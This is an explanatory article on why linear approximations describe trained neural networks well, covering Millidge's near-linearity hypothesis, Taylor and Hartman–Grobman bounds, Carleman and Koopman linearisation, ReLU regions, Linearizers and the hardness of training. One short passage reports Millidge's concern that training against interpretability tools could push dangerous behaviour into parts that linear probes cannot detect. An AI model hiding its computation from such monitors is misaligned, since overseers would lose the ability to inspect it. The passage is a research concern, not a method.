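# Linear approximation of trained neural networks, and whether their apparent linearity reflects how they compute

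## What it means to call a trained network linear

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. People choose the form of the function, and a training procedure sets the constants through many small changes that bring the output closer to the targets in the training examples. The resulting function is nonlinear, so doubling the input does not generally double the output, and the response to the sum of two inputs is not generally the sum of the responses to each. Nonlinear functions as large as a modern network are hard to analyse, so researchers often replace the network, or part of it, with a linear function, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

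These linear approximations describe, predict and steer trained networks better than the networks' design would suggest, and researchers disagree about why. Networks may do much of their computation linearly. Another possibility is that linear methods miss anything nonlinear, so their users find linear structure wherever they look. Or a linear function may closely match a network on familiar inputs even though the network computes its outputs quite differently.

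### The parts of a network

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each number in the result, which gives σ(Wx + b). The entries of W and b are the network's weights. They change during training and then stay the same for every input. A layer's activation is the vector it produces for a particular input. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces each number s with max(s, 0). This is equivalent to multiplying s by a gate, a factor that equals 1 when s is positive and 0 otherwise.

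Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write layer ℓ as two additions to that vector:

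h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ the stream as it leaves. The attention block, Attn, carries information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of proportions that add up to one and uses them to mix vectors drawn from the tokens in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each token separately and computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂. Transformers also contain normalisation steps, which rescale the vector to a standard size. Barez and colleagues leave these out of the formulas because, for a fixed input, normalisation is close to multiplying by a constant matrix and adding a constant vector. This approximation differs between inputs because the scaling factor changes from one input to the next.

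### Linear and affine maps

A function f is linear if it is additive, meaning f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and if f(kx) = k f(x), for all vectors x and y and every number k. Multiplication by a matrix meets both conditions, and every linear map between finite-dimensional spaces is multiplication by some matrix. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) extends this correspondence to networks without a nonlinear activation function σ, which are also linear maps, and notes that it no longer holds when nonlinear functions are added.

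A function of the form f(x) = Ax + b, where b is a constant vector, is affine. Strictly, it is linear only if b is zero, because f(x) + f(y) includes b twice while f(x + y) includes it once. Writers on machine learning often ignore the difference. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), for instance, calls any function of this form linear. It notes that even this looser condition is restrictive, because the value and slope of such a function at a single point determine it everywhere.

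Stacking layers adds nothing if every layer is affine. Two in a row give

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is a single affine layer with matrix W₂W₁. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses this to explain why networks alternate linear steps with nonlinear ones: without the nonlinear steps, a network of a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can.

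A single affine layer cannot compute some very simple functions. One example is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. Any affine f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but for exclusive or the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. Adding one ReLU is enough to fix this, since x + y − 2·max(x + y − 1, 0) gives the right answer in all four cases. The max is the only nonlinear operation in that formula, and the formula fails without it.

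### The claim that networks are almost linear

In April 2023 Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, published a blog post with the title *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*. It drew together results that researchers had until then mostly discussed apart. Millidge called the argument "pretty speculative" and the evidence circumstantial, but there was a good deal of it:

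- In the internal space of some image generators, moving along one direction adds sunglasses to a face, and moving along another gives it long hair.
- Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations, recover many properties of the input.
- The logit lens, a method that applies a language model's final output step to the activations of a middle layer, yields sensible words.
- Researchers can edit a fact in a language model by adding a very simple matrix to one of its weight matrices, and can often remove a concept by erasing a few directions from its activations.
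- Averaging the weights of two models that started from the same trained model often gives a working model. The weight changes from separate rounds of further training can also be added together, with roughly the combined effect.

Millidge argued that if the claim held, networks would be much easier to control than most people working on AI safety assumed. Researchers could find the direction for a concept, then measure, amplify or remove it. One hoped-for use was an internal lie detector.

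The post offered six possible explanations. Abstractions in the world may combine by addition. Training may favour simple functions, and linear ones are simple. Linear representations may generalise and compress well, which matters more as the training data become more varied. Strongly nonlinear functions are hard to learn in small steps, and designers have settled on functions such as ReLU that are nearly linear. Very wide networks may change so little during training that a first-order approximation in the weights describes them throughout. Finally, networks may merely seem linear because people perceive only linear features and overlook the rest.

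A commenter on Millidge's post wrote the two conditions for linearity with approximate signs, f(x₁ + x₂) ≈ f(x₁) + f(x₂) and f(kx) ≈ k f(x), and asked what the inputs and outputs of f were supposed to be. They could be activations, weights, or changes in weights since the start of training. Millidge's evidence touched on nearly all of these, but linearity in each is a separate claim.

### Linear in what?

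The most literal reading is that the network is linear in its input. For an image classifier, this would mean that adding two photographs pixel by pixel adds their scores for every class, and that doubling the contrast doubles the scores. Commenters noticed that the sum of two photographs looks like one transparent picture laid over another, which may resemble neither object. Another commenter proposed computing f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) on a standard dataset and checking whether the difference is small. Millidge replied that this was never the claim, and that linearity of the whole input-output map is "clearly false".

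A network can instead be linear in its weights. One commenter illustrated this with f = a sin(x) + b cos(y). With x and y fixed, f is linear in a and b, so doubling both doubles f. But f is not linear in x. With a = 1 and b = 0, doubling x from π/2 to π takes f from 1 to 0, whereas a linear function would go to 2. Statistics uses the word in the same way. In *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, a "linear model" is y = Σ wᵢφᵢ(x), which is linear in the weights wᵢ even if the functions φᵢ are nonlinear in x. The use of ReLU therefore doesn't contradict the claim that very wide networks are nearly linear in their weights, which has its own mathematical theory.

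Calling a network linear can mean that each layer's activation is a linear function of the previous layer's. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the residual stream is not linear in this sense, although people often say it is because every block adds its output to the stream. A late activation is the sum of the earlier blocks' outputs, each with coefficient 1, but each output depends nonlinearly on the stream that the block received. Hewitt adds that activations in a network without a residual stream are also weighted sums of layer outputs, with coefficient 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others, so this description gives no special reason to use linear methods. His argument seems right, and if so, the residual architecture does not make empirical tests of linearity any less necessary.

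Other claims concern concepts. A concept is linearly readable if, for some direction b, the product b·h with the activation h tracks how strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions is close to this, although Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, counted at least three distinct things that go by the name. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), preferred to reserve "linear representation" for features that combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling, whether or not each one occupies a single direction. A layer can also store features as a linear sum from which no linear probe recovers them accurately. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat an activation as a sum of feature vectors and ask how many neurons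 a layer needs for the features to be decoded if at most k are present at once. The number grows roughly in proportion to k if the decoder may take any form, but roughly as k² if it must be linear.

Finally, behaviour may change in proportion to a vector added to an activation, so that adding 2v has twice the effect of adding v. The network's design does not guarantee this. Hewitt observes that adding v to the residual stream at some layer does not simply shift the later stream by v, because every subsequent block receives a changed input and produces a different output. Hewitt accepts that such additions often work to some extent, perhaps because residual connections make such functions easier to learn, and asks researchers to judge the methods by their results.

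None of these claims implies all the others. For example, a network with one hidden value s and output max(s, 0) has a perfectly readable s, but its output is not linear in s.

Millidge replied to the commenters that the claim was about a hidden feature space. As a deliberate oversimplification, Millidge suggested thinking of a network as a nonlinear encoder that turns the input into a vector z, followed by a nonlinear decoder that turns z into the output. Adding or scaling z vectors then mostly corresponds to adding or scaling recognisable features. This picture combines the claim about reading concepts with the claim about adding vectors. When asked about contrary evidence, Millidge guessed that feature representations are "90% linear", but called the number completely uncalibrated.

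Calling a trained network linear is informative only if the choice of coordinates is restricted. Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, start from the fact that linearity depends on how one defines addition and scaling. For example, cubing a positive number is nonlinear, but on a logarithmic scale it is multiplication by 3. They build networks of the form g₂⁻¹(A g₁(x)), where A is a matrix and g₁ and g₂ are invertible nonlinear networks. These networks are exactly linear in the coordinates that g₁ and g₂ define, and the paper proves that they can fit any finite set of examples as closely as one likes. It is therefore always possible to find coordinates in which a network's behaviour on a dataset is linear, and doing so reveals nothing particular about that network. Millidge's claim is informative because it concerns coordinates the trained network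 already has, its activations, and directions that match features people can name.

### Whether linear tools could find anything else

The last of Millidge's six causes, that observers can detect only linear structure, would undercut the other five, because observers would then collect linear findings from any network. Millidge named this as the failure case, since the undetected parts might be the dangerous ones, and training a model against interpretability tools could push more of its behaviour there. A commenter made the related complaint that machine-learning researchers know linear algebra better than any other mathematics, and that this familiarity may be "a hammer that makes everything look like a nail". The commenter also found it suspicious that so many people with such good command of the tools had not yet produced decisive evidence.

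Millidge returned to the problem in *learning linear representations through implicit subspace selection* (December 2023). Researchers fit a linear model and treat what is left over as noise. The remainder might instead be a nonlinear part plus a small amount of noise, and the linear fit alone would not distinguish the two cases.

This worry is serious for probes, because a linear probe can detect only what a linear function can pick up. It is less serious for experiments that change activations or weights, where the prediction can visibly fail. For example, the face might not acquire sunglasses, or the merged model might produce nonsense. Even in those experiments, the published successes come from directions and models that researchers chose to try. One commenter in the discussion also pointed to direct evidence that some information is encoded nonlinearly. In work on erasing concepts from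 text representations, methods that removed what one kind of nonlinear function could detect still left information that other kinds could extract.

### A close fit that misses the mechanism

A further comment guessed that networks behave almost linearly on inputs like their training data and strongly nonlinearly elsewhere. A very small case shows how that can happen. Suppose a network receives one number s, spread evenly between −1 and 9, and computes max(s, 0). The straight line that fits its output best, in the sense of least squared error, is

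0.972s + 0.162.

The line accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the output (R² = 0.997), and its typical error is about 0.16 on outputs that run up to 9. This is an excellent fit by the usual standards, but the line has no gate, so at s = −10 it gives about −9.6 where the network gives 0.

The high R² depends as much on the inputs as on the network. Nine tenths of the inputs lie above zero, where max(s, 0) is a straight line. If s is instead spread evenly between −5 and 5, the best line for the same network has an R² of only 0.80, and if s is between 0 and 10, the fit is perfect. An R² reported without the input distribution is therefore weak evidence of how nonlinear a network is.

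We can also change a quantity inside the network while keeping the input fixed. Suppose s stays at 5, where the line and the network agree to within 0.03, and we force the gate to 0. The network's output drops from 5 to 0, but the line still gives 5.02 because nothing in it corresponds to the gate. Here the line fails to describe the network's mechanism, which consists of the intermediate quantities the network computes and the way each one causes the next.

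There are therefore two tests for the evidence in the following sections. The first is whether the approximation matches the network on ordinary inputs, like those used in training or in fitting the approximation. The second is whether it still matches when someone moves the inputs outside that range or alters an internal state. The fitted line passes the first test and fails the second. That may not matter to someone who only needs outputs for s between −1 and 9, and whether such a line explains anything has long been disputed.

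Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for the more demanding standard in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require. They write that an interpretation that has found a real mechanism should predict which interventions would change the behaviour, and how the network will behave under controlled shifts in the data that preserve the mechanism but break competing shortcuts. Approximations of real networks do fall short of this standard. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) simplified trained models, for example by keeping only the few strongest directions in the vectors from which attention computes its proportions. The simplified models matched the originals less closely on unfamiliar kinds of input than on familiar ones. The gap also appeared in models of computer code on programming languages absent from training.

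## When a nonlinear system can be treated as linear

A tangent depends on a single point, unlike the line fitted to max(s, 0), which depended on a whole range of inputs. Calculus gives a bound on the tangent's error at any distance from that point. Other methods make a nonlinear system exactly linear by adding infinitely many variables or by changing coordinates.

### How far to trust a tangent

For a function f of one variable, the first-order Taylor expansion at a point a is

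f(x) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)(x − a).

This is the tangent line at a. When f has many inputs and outputs, the slope f′(a) becomes the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of each output with respect to each input, evaluated at a.

The error depends on how sharply f bends. If the second derivative stays between −M and M everywhere between a and x, the tangent is wrong by at most

½M(x − a)².

The error bound grows with curvature and with the square of the distance from a, so doubling the distance quadruples the bound. The error is guaranteed to stay within ε at distances up to √(2ε/M) from a. The same holds with many variables if M bounds the curvature in every direction.

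Textbooks often state the idea without the bound. *Advanced linear algebra* (2025), for example, writes f(x) = Ax + o(‖x‖) near a point where f is zero, which means the error shrinks faster than the distance to that point. This is enough to define the derivative, but finding a distance at which the error becomes acceptable requires M.

Most of this section uses the example f(x) = −x + x². Its tangent at 0 is −x and its second derivative is 2, so the bound on the error is x², which here equals the error exactly. The error is 10 per cent of the tangent's value at x = 0.1 and 90 per cent at x = 0.9.

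The bound requires a second derivative, and a ReLU has none at zero. The tangent to max(s, 0) at s = 0.01 is the line s, which is exact for every positive s. For negative s, its error is |s|. The curvature at a point near a kink therefore doesn't show how far from that point the tangent stays accurate.

### Long-run behaviour near an equilibrium

Taylor's bound limits the approximation error for a single evaluation of f. In a dynamical system, f gives the rate of change of a state x at every moment, x′ = f(x), so small errors can build up over time. The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives conditions under which the linear approximation still has the right long-run behaviour.

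The theorem concerns an equilibrium, a state where f is zero and the system does not change. Let J be the Jacobian of f at the equilibrium, and let u be the displacement from it. The linearised system is u′ = Ju. Its solutions are built from terms of the form e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of J. The real part of λ sets the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part sets the speed of rotation. If f has a continuous first derivative and no eigenvalue of J has a real part of zero, then a continuous, invertible change of coordinates turns the true trajectories into those of the linearised system in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

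Each condition matters:

- At a point that is not an equilibrium, the constant f(a) dominates, and the system drifts out of the area where the approximation holds.
- A nonzero real part means that the linear term pushes trajectories in or out along every direction. Close enough to the equilibrium, the neglected terms are too small to reverse that push. When a real part is zero there is no push to reverse, and the neglected terms decide what happens.
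- The result is local, and the theorem gives no size for the neighbourhood.

A system in the plane shows what goes wrong when real parts are zero:

x′ = −y + c·x(x² + y²)

y′ = x + c·y(x² + y²)

At the origin, J has eigenvalues i and −i, so the linearised system circles forever at a constant distance from the origin, whatever the value of c. In polar coordinates, where r is the distance from the origin and θ is the angle, the true system is r′ = cr³ and θ′ = 1. With c = −1 it spirals inward, taking about 24 turns to halve its distance if it starts from r = 0.1. With c = 1 it spirals outward, and from the same starting distance it reaches infinity after about eight turns.

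The tangent's error in the rate of change at r = 0.1 is only 1 per cent, yet the tangent gives the wrong long-run outcome in both cases. A linearisation can still be right when the real parts are zero. The Duffing oscillator, x″ = x − x³, has two equilibria that the linearised system circles, and the true system circles them too because it conserves energy. When the real parts are zero, the Jacobian alone therefore does not determine whether the true system behaves like its linearisation.

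Even where the theorem applies, "the same behaviour" is a loose standard, because a continuous change of coordinates can stretch distances without limit. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, recall the long-known fact that every stable linear system is equivalent in this sense to y′ = −y in the same number of dimensions. A system that spirals into the centre therefore counts as the same as one that moves straight towards it.

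Kvalheim and Sontag also proved that the condition on real parts is unnecessary if the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, meaning that nearby trajectories stay near it and converge to it. Such a system matches any stable linear system of the same dimension. The inward spiral above is therefore linear in suitable coordinates, although it does not match its own linearisation. For example, keeping the angle and replacing r by ρ = e^(−1/(2r²)) gives ρ′ = −ρ exactly. This map distorts distances extremely, sending the circle of radius 0.1 to one of radius 2 × 10⁻²².

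These results transfer only partly to neural networks. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same update, and a version of the Hartman–Grobman theorem covers repeated maps, provided no eigenvalue has absolute value 1. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of different layers, so it has no long-run behavior for the theorem to describe. Taylor's bound still applies to each smooth layer.

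### Exact linearity with infinitely many variables

In 1932 the Swedish mathematician Torsten Carleman found a way to keep the terms that the tangent drops. His method treats each power of x as a new variable. For x′ = −x + x², let y₁ = x, y₂ = x², and in general y_k = x^k. The chain rule gives

y_k′ = k·x^(k−1)·(−x + x²) = −k·y_k + k·y_(k+1).

Every equation in this chain is linear, since no variable multiplies another. But the equation for y₁ contains y₂, the equation for y₂ contains y₃, and the chain never ends. To compute anything, one has to cut it at some order N by dropping y_(N+1). Order 1 is the ordinary tangent, x′ = −x. Order 2 leaves y₁′ = −y₁ + y₂ and y₂′ = −2y₂, whose solution from a starting value x₀ is

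x₀e^(−t) + x₀²(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)).

This equation also has an exact solution to compare with:

x(t) = x₀e^(−t) / (1 − x₀(1 − e^(−t))).

The table gives the values at t = 1.

| Starting value | Exact | Tangent | Order 2 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0393 | 0.0368 | 0.0391 | 0.0393 |
| 0.9 | 0.768 | 0.331 | 0.519 | 0.765 |
| 2 | none (infinite at t = 0.693) | 0.736 | 1.67 | 26.3 |
| −2 | −0.325 | −0.736 | 0.194 | 3.06 |

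The accuracy of each approximation in the table depends only on its order N and on q = x₀(1 − e^(−t)). The order-N approximation equals the exact solution multiplied by 1 − q^N, so its relative error is q^N. At t = 1, starting from x₀ = 0.1 gives q = 0.063, and the tangent (N = 1) is within 7 per cent of the exact solution. Starting from x₀ = 0.9 gives q = 0.569, and the tangent is off by more than half the true value, but the order-10 approximation has an error below half a per cent.

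Solutions that start below the equilibrium at x = 1 decay to zero, and those that start above it grow to infinity in finite time. The tangent at 0 decays from every starting point, so above 1 it gives the wrong direction of change as well as the wrong amount. Higher-order approximations approach the true solution until it becomes infinite, but no finite order can reproduce the growth to infinity, because a finite linear system with constant coefficients cannot reach infinity in finite time.

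The last row is more surprising. The true solution starting from −2 decays smoothly to zero, but after t = 0.693, q is below −1 and each extra order makes the approximation worse. Keeping more terms therefore helps only within a limited range of states and times.

Forets and Pouly (2017), in *Explicit Error Bounds for Carleman Linearization*, derived a bound that anticipates this. For this equation it gives an error of at most

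a^(N+1)·(1 − e^(−t))^N,

where a is the largest absolute value that x takes up to time t. The bound shrinks as N grows only while a(1 − e^(−t)) is below 1. From −2 that condition fails at t = 0.693, exactly when the approximation starts to diverge.

Such bounds matter to engineers who need to prove that a system will never enter an unsafe state. Boreale and Collodi (2026), in *New convergence results for Carleman linearization*, note that an ordinary linearisation has to be recomputed as the state moves, whereas a truncated Carleman system can be built once and reused. Their bound is the same as Forets and Pouly's for the equation above, but it does better on more complicated systems because it works with the original polynomial, while the older method first converts the system to quadratic form. On two standard test oscillators, it guaranteed convergence over longer time intervals.

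The main obstacle is the number of variables. In the form that Forets and Pouly use, a state of n numbers needs n + n² + … + n^N variables at order N. A state of a thousand numbers, which is small for a layer of a modern language model, needs more than a billion variables at order 3.

### The Koopman operator

A year before Carleman, the mathematician Bernard Koopman had proposed following measurements of a system in place of its state. A measurement g assigns a number to each state. If F moves the system forward by one step, the Koopman operator K turns g into the measurement that gives, now, the value g will have one step later:

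(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

This operator is linear, meaning that K(ag + bh) = aKg + bKh for any measurements g and h and any numbers a and b. This follows from the definitions of adding and scaling functions, so it holds whether F describes a pendulum, the weather or a layer of a neural network. Having an exactly linear Koopman description therefore doesn't distinguish one system from another. The drawback is that K acts on the space of all measurements, which has infinitely many dimensions. When the measurements are powers of x, the description is closely related to Carleman's.

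The practical hope is to find a few measurements that suffice. As Brunton, Budišić and colleagues explain in *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021), the best candidates are eigenfunctions, measurements that K only multiplies by a constant. The equation x′ = −x + x² has a convenient one. Let z = x/(1 − x). Then

z′ = x′/(1 − x)² = −x/(1 − x) = −z.

A single variable, z, now replaces the infinite chain exactly. If x starts at 0.9, z starts at 9 and falls to 3.31 by t = 1. Converting back with x = z/(1 + z) gives 0.768, the exact answer. In a sense, z still contains the chain, because z = x + x² + x³ + … when x is between −1 and 1.

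This coordinate works for x below 1 and grows without limit as x approaches 1. In *Linearizability of flows by embeddings*, Kvalheim and Arathoon (2023) proved a similar result for the basin of attraction of any stable state, meaning all the states that eventually end up there. If finitely many continuous coordinates tell apart all the states in the basin and make the system linear, they must grow without limit toward the basin's edge.

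No finite set of such coordinates can cover both equilibria of x′ = −x + x². A solution between 0 and 1 approaches 0 as time runs forward and 1 as time runs backward. In a finite linear system, every solution is a sum of growing, decaying, oscillating and constant terms. A solution that approaches a limit in both directions of time must therefore be constant, so it cannot go from one equilibrium to another.

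Some nonlinear systems do close up after a few variables. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, studied a family that includes

x₁′ = μx₁, x₂′ = λ(x₂ − x₁²).

Adding the variable x₁² gives an exact linear system in three variables, because the rate of change of x₁² is 2μx₁². The same paper claimed that a finite linear model containing the original variables can exist only if the system has a single isolated equilibrium. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, showed that this is false in two or more dimensions. They started from a linear system in three dimensions with a line of equilibria and built a curved surface, made up of the system's trajectories, that meets the line at two points. Restricted to this surface,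 the system is nonlinear and has two isolated equilibria. The obstruction to a finite linear model comes from paths that join equilibria, as in x′ = −x + x², so having several equilibria is not enough to rule one out.

When researchers have only recordings of a system, they often use dynamic mode decomposition, which fits the matrix that best maps each recorded state to the next. According to Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, this method works for linear and periodic behaviour but cannot represent several equilibria or chaos. It does not give a reasonable model of the Lorenz system, the standard example of chaos.

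### ReLU networks are affine in pieces

A network built from affine layers and ReLUs needs no added variables to be exactly affine, provided that the input stays within a certain region. For one hidden layer, write the gates as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The network computes

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

D depends on x, which is what makes f nonlinear. But a small change in x usually switches no gate, and while D stays the same,

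f(x) = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂),

which is affine. The matrix W₂DW₁ is the Jacobian, and the Taylor error within the region is zero. Deeper networks have one such D for each hidden layer. Flat boundaries, where some ReLU switches, divide the input space into these regions. The formula for exclusive or, x + y − 2·max(x + y − 1, 0), has two: the output is x + y where x + y is below 1, and 2 − x − y where it is above.

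Every ReLU network is exactly affine within each region, even one with random weights, so this property is no evidence that training produces linear computation. A network can approximate a sine wave with thousands of short straight pieces and be exactly affine on each. Better evidence would be that the regions are large compared with the distance between ordinary inputs, or that neighbouring regions have nearly the same matrix. There can be an enormous number of regions, since a hundred ReLUs have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible on-off patterns. Most of these patterns cannot occur when the network has few inputs. With two inputs and all hundred ReLUs in one hidden layer, there can be at most 5,051 regions.

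Standard transformers do not divide this way, because attention multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input, and many models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Researchers can still compute a language model's Jacobian at a single input.

### Linearizers and the choice of coordinates

The variable z made one equation linear through a change of coordinates that took some algebra to find. The networks of Berman and colleagues, which have the form g₂⁻¹(A g₁(x)), learn such changes of coordinates from data. The researchers call them Linearizers and presented them at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A Linearizer is linear under a new addition and a new scaling, which each invertible map g defines:

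u ⊕ v = g⁻¹(g(u) + g(v))

k ⊙ u = g⁻¹(k·g(u))

The operations on inputs come from g₁, and those on outputs come from g₂. The proof that the network is linear is short, because each g cancels with its inverse and leaves only the matrix.

The equation x′ = −x + x² has this form on the interval from 0 to 1, with g(x) = x/(1 − x) as both maps and e^(−t) as A. Under the new addition, 0.5 ⊕ 0.5 is 2/3. A solution that starts at 2/3 reaches 0.424 at t = 1. One that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.269, and 0.269 ⊕ 0.269 is also 0.424. Ordinary addition fails this test, because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, an equilibrium where the system stays, while 0.269 + 0.269 is 0.538.

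When the two maps are the same, applying the network N times is equivalent to raising A to the power N. Berman and colleagues used this to combine an image generator's many small steps into one. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, 100 steps scored 127 and the single combined step scored 131. They acknowledge that neither is competitive with leading generators. A follow-up, *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026), proves the same kind of linearity for maps that have an inverse on only one side.

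A Linearizer cannot represent every function. A linear map sends either one input or infinitely many to zero, so a Linearizer cannot send exactly three inputs to zero. Such limits hardly matter on a finite dataset, because the extra zeros can lie where there are no data.

How much the matrix A describes about the function depends on how freely the coordinates can be chosen. If g₁ and g₂ are separate and unrestricted, they can absorb every rotation and rescaling in A. Berman and colleagues point out that A can then be reduced to a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, and only its rank, the number of ones, still describes the function. If the same map must be used for both input and output, the eigenvalues of A also describe the function.

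Calling a system "linear" therefore means little until the permitted coordinates are fixed. The same problem arises when researchers use a map of unlimited flexibility to translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. A linear probe is more constrained because it can apply only a single affine map to the activations the network produces. Averaging measurements over many nonlinear units may also make a system look linear, as in some brain recordings.

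## Why large nonlinear systems are hard to solve exactly

Even large systems of linear equations are easy to solve exactly. Elimination uses one equation to remove one unknown from all the other equations, then repeats. For n equations in n unknowns, this takes about n³ arithmetic operations, so a thousand equations need roughly a billion, which a laptop can do quickly. The equations left after each round are still linear, so they never become more complicated.

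Eliminating an unknown from a system of quadratic equations can raise the degree. Take x² + y² = 5 and xy = 2. Substituting y = 2/x into the first equation gives x⁴ − 5x² + 4 = 0, which has degree 4 and the solutions x = 1, −1, 2 and −2. Each additional quadratic equation and unknown can double the degree again. By Bézout's theorem, n quadratic equations in n unknowns have at most 2ⁿ isolated complex solutions, and for most choices of coefficients they have exactly that many.

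Having many solutions does not make a system hard. The equations x_i² = x_i, one for each of n unknowns, have 2ⁿ solutions, because each unknown can be 0 or 1, and anyone can write one down. The difficulty starts when we add a single linear equation:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = T.

A solution now corresponds to a subset of the whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ that adds up to T, and deciding whether one exists is the subset-sum problem. With the numbers 14, 23, 31, 42 and 57, the first four add up to 110, but no subset adds up to 100. The direct way to check a target is to try all 32 subsets, and each extra number doubles how many there are.

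Subset-sum is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's length. For subset-sum, the proof is the subset itself. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven. Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are large. When T is small, a computer can solve it in about nT steps by building a table of all reachable sums.

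Most nonlinear differential equations have no closed-form solution, meaning no formula gives the state at any time directly, as one does for x′ = −x + x². A computer can still follow the solution in small steps, but in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every second, a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 1 after about 33 seconds, and measuring the starting state to ten more digits extends that time by only another 33 seconds.

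Neither obstacle arises when a trained network processes an input. The network is an explicit formula with a fixed number of steps, and evaluating it takes time roughly proportional to its size. The hard problems about networks resemble subset-sum in that they require determining whether there is a set of weights, an input or a group of neurons with a given property.

### The existential theory of the reals

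Weights can be any real numbers, unlike the solutions to subset-sum, which are whole numbers. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys ∃ℝ (read "exists R"), the complexity class for problems with real unknowns. A problem is in ∃ℝ if a computer can translate it in polynomial time into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. Inequalities don't make this question harder, because an equation with an extra unknown can replace each one. For example, x < y holds exactly when (y − x)z² = 1 has a real solution z.

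The subset-sum encoding shows that ∃ℝ includes all of NP. ∃ℝ may be larger, because the usual proof that a problem is in NP, writing down a solution and checking it, fails when the solution is too long to write down. The equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on take one short line each, but x₃₁ has more than a billion binary digits. Other systems have only irrational solutions. Schaefer and colleagues report that ∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and that NP = ∃ℝ is possible but seems unlikely.

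Such problems can be hard even when they are small. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) give the example of packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square. A small set of polynomial conditions describes the problem, but mathematicians then knew only that the smallest square's side is between about 3.788 and 3.878.

### Training a network to a given error

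Abrahamsen and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether, for a given network layout, training data and error threshold, any weights bring the total error down to the threshold. They proved that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete, or as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete with one hidden layer, three outputs, data made only of zeros and ones, a threshold of zero, and the identity as activation function, which makes the network affine in its input.

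That last condition may seem surprising, but a network can be linear in its input and nonlinear in its weights. The smallest example is f(x) = w₂w₁x. Doubling x doubles the output, while doubling both weights quadruples it. A training example with input 1 and target 1 requires

w₂w₁ = 1,

which is a quadratic equation in the weights. With L layers the products contain L weights each, and squaring the error doubles the degree again.

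The hardness proof encodes equations as training examples. One kind of example forces two weights to multiply to 1, as above. Another activates several paths through the network at once and forces their weights to sum to a given value. Deciding whether a system of equations has a solution is ∃ℝ-complete even when every equation has the form x + y = z or xy = 1, so training data can express any problem in the class.

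Training a linear network can be hard only if particular connections are left out. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, training is easy. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) explains that the product W₂W₁ can then be any matrix whose rank is at most the width of the hidden layer. Finding the best such matrix under squared error is a standard statistical problem, reduced-rank regression, with an explicit solution. The same is true with more layers, except that the narrowest one limits the rank. Products of weights are therefore not enough to make training hard. Abrahamsen and colleagues had conjectured that fully connected networks would be hard to train with either identity or ReLU activations, but the conjecture is false for the identity.

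With ReLUs, much of the difficulty is finding which gates are on for each training example. Suppose we know this for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Each hidden neuron contributes v·max(w·x + b, 0), and since a ReLU lets positive factors pass through, we can move the size of v into w and b and leave v as 1 or −1. The output is then affine in the remaining unknown weights, so finding the best ones is a tractable least-squares problem with linear constraints. An exact algorithm can therefore try every gate pattern. Brand and colleagues extended this method to deeper networks in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. For a network of fixed size, the running time is polynomial in the number of examples, but the polynomial's degree can be very high. A single ReLU with two inputs can divide a thousand examples into on and off in about a million ways, so ten of them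 have about 10⁶⁰ combinations.

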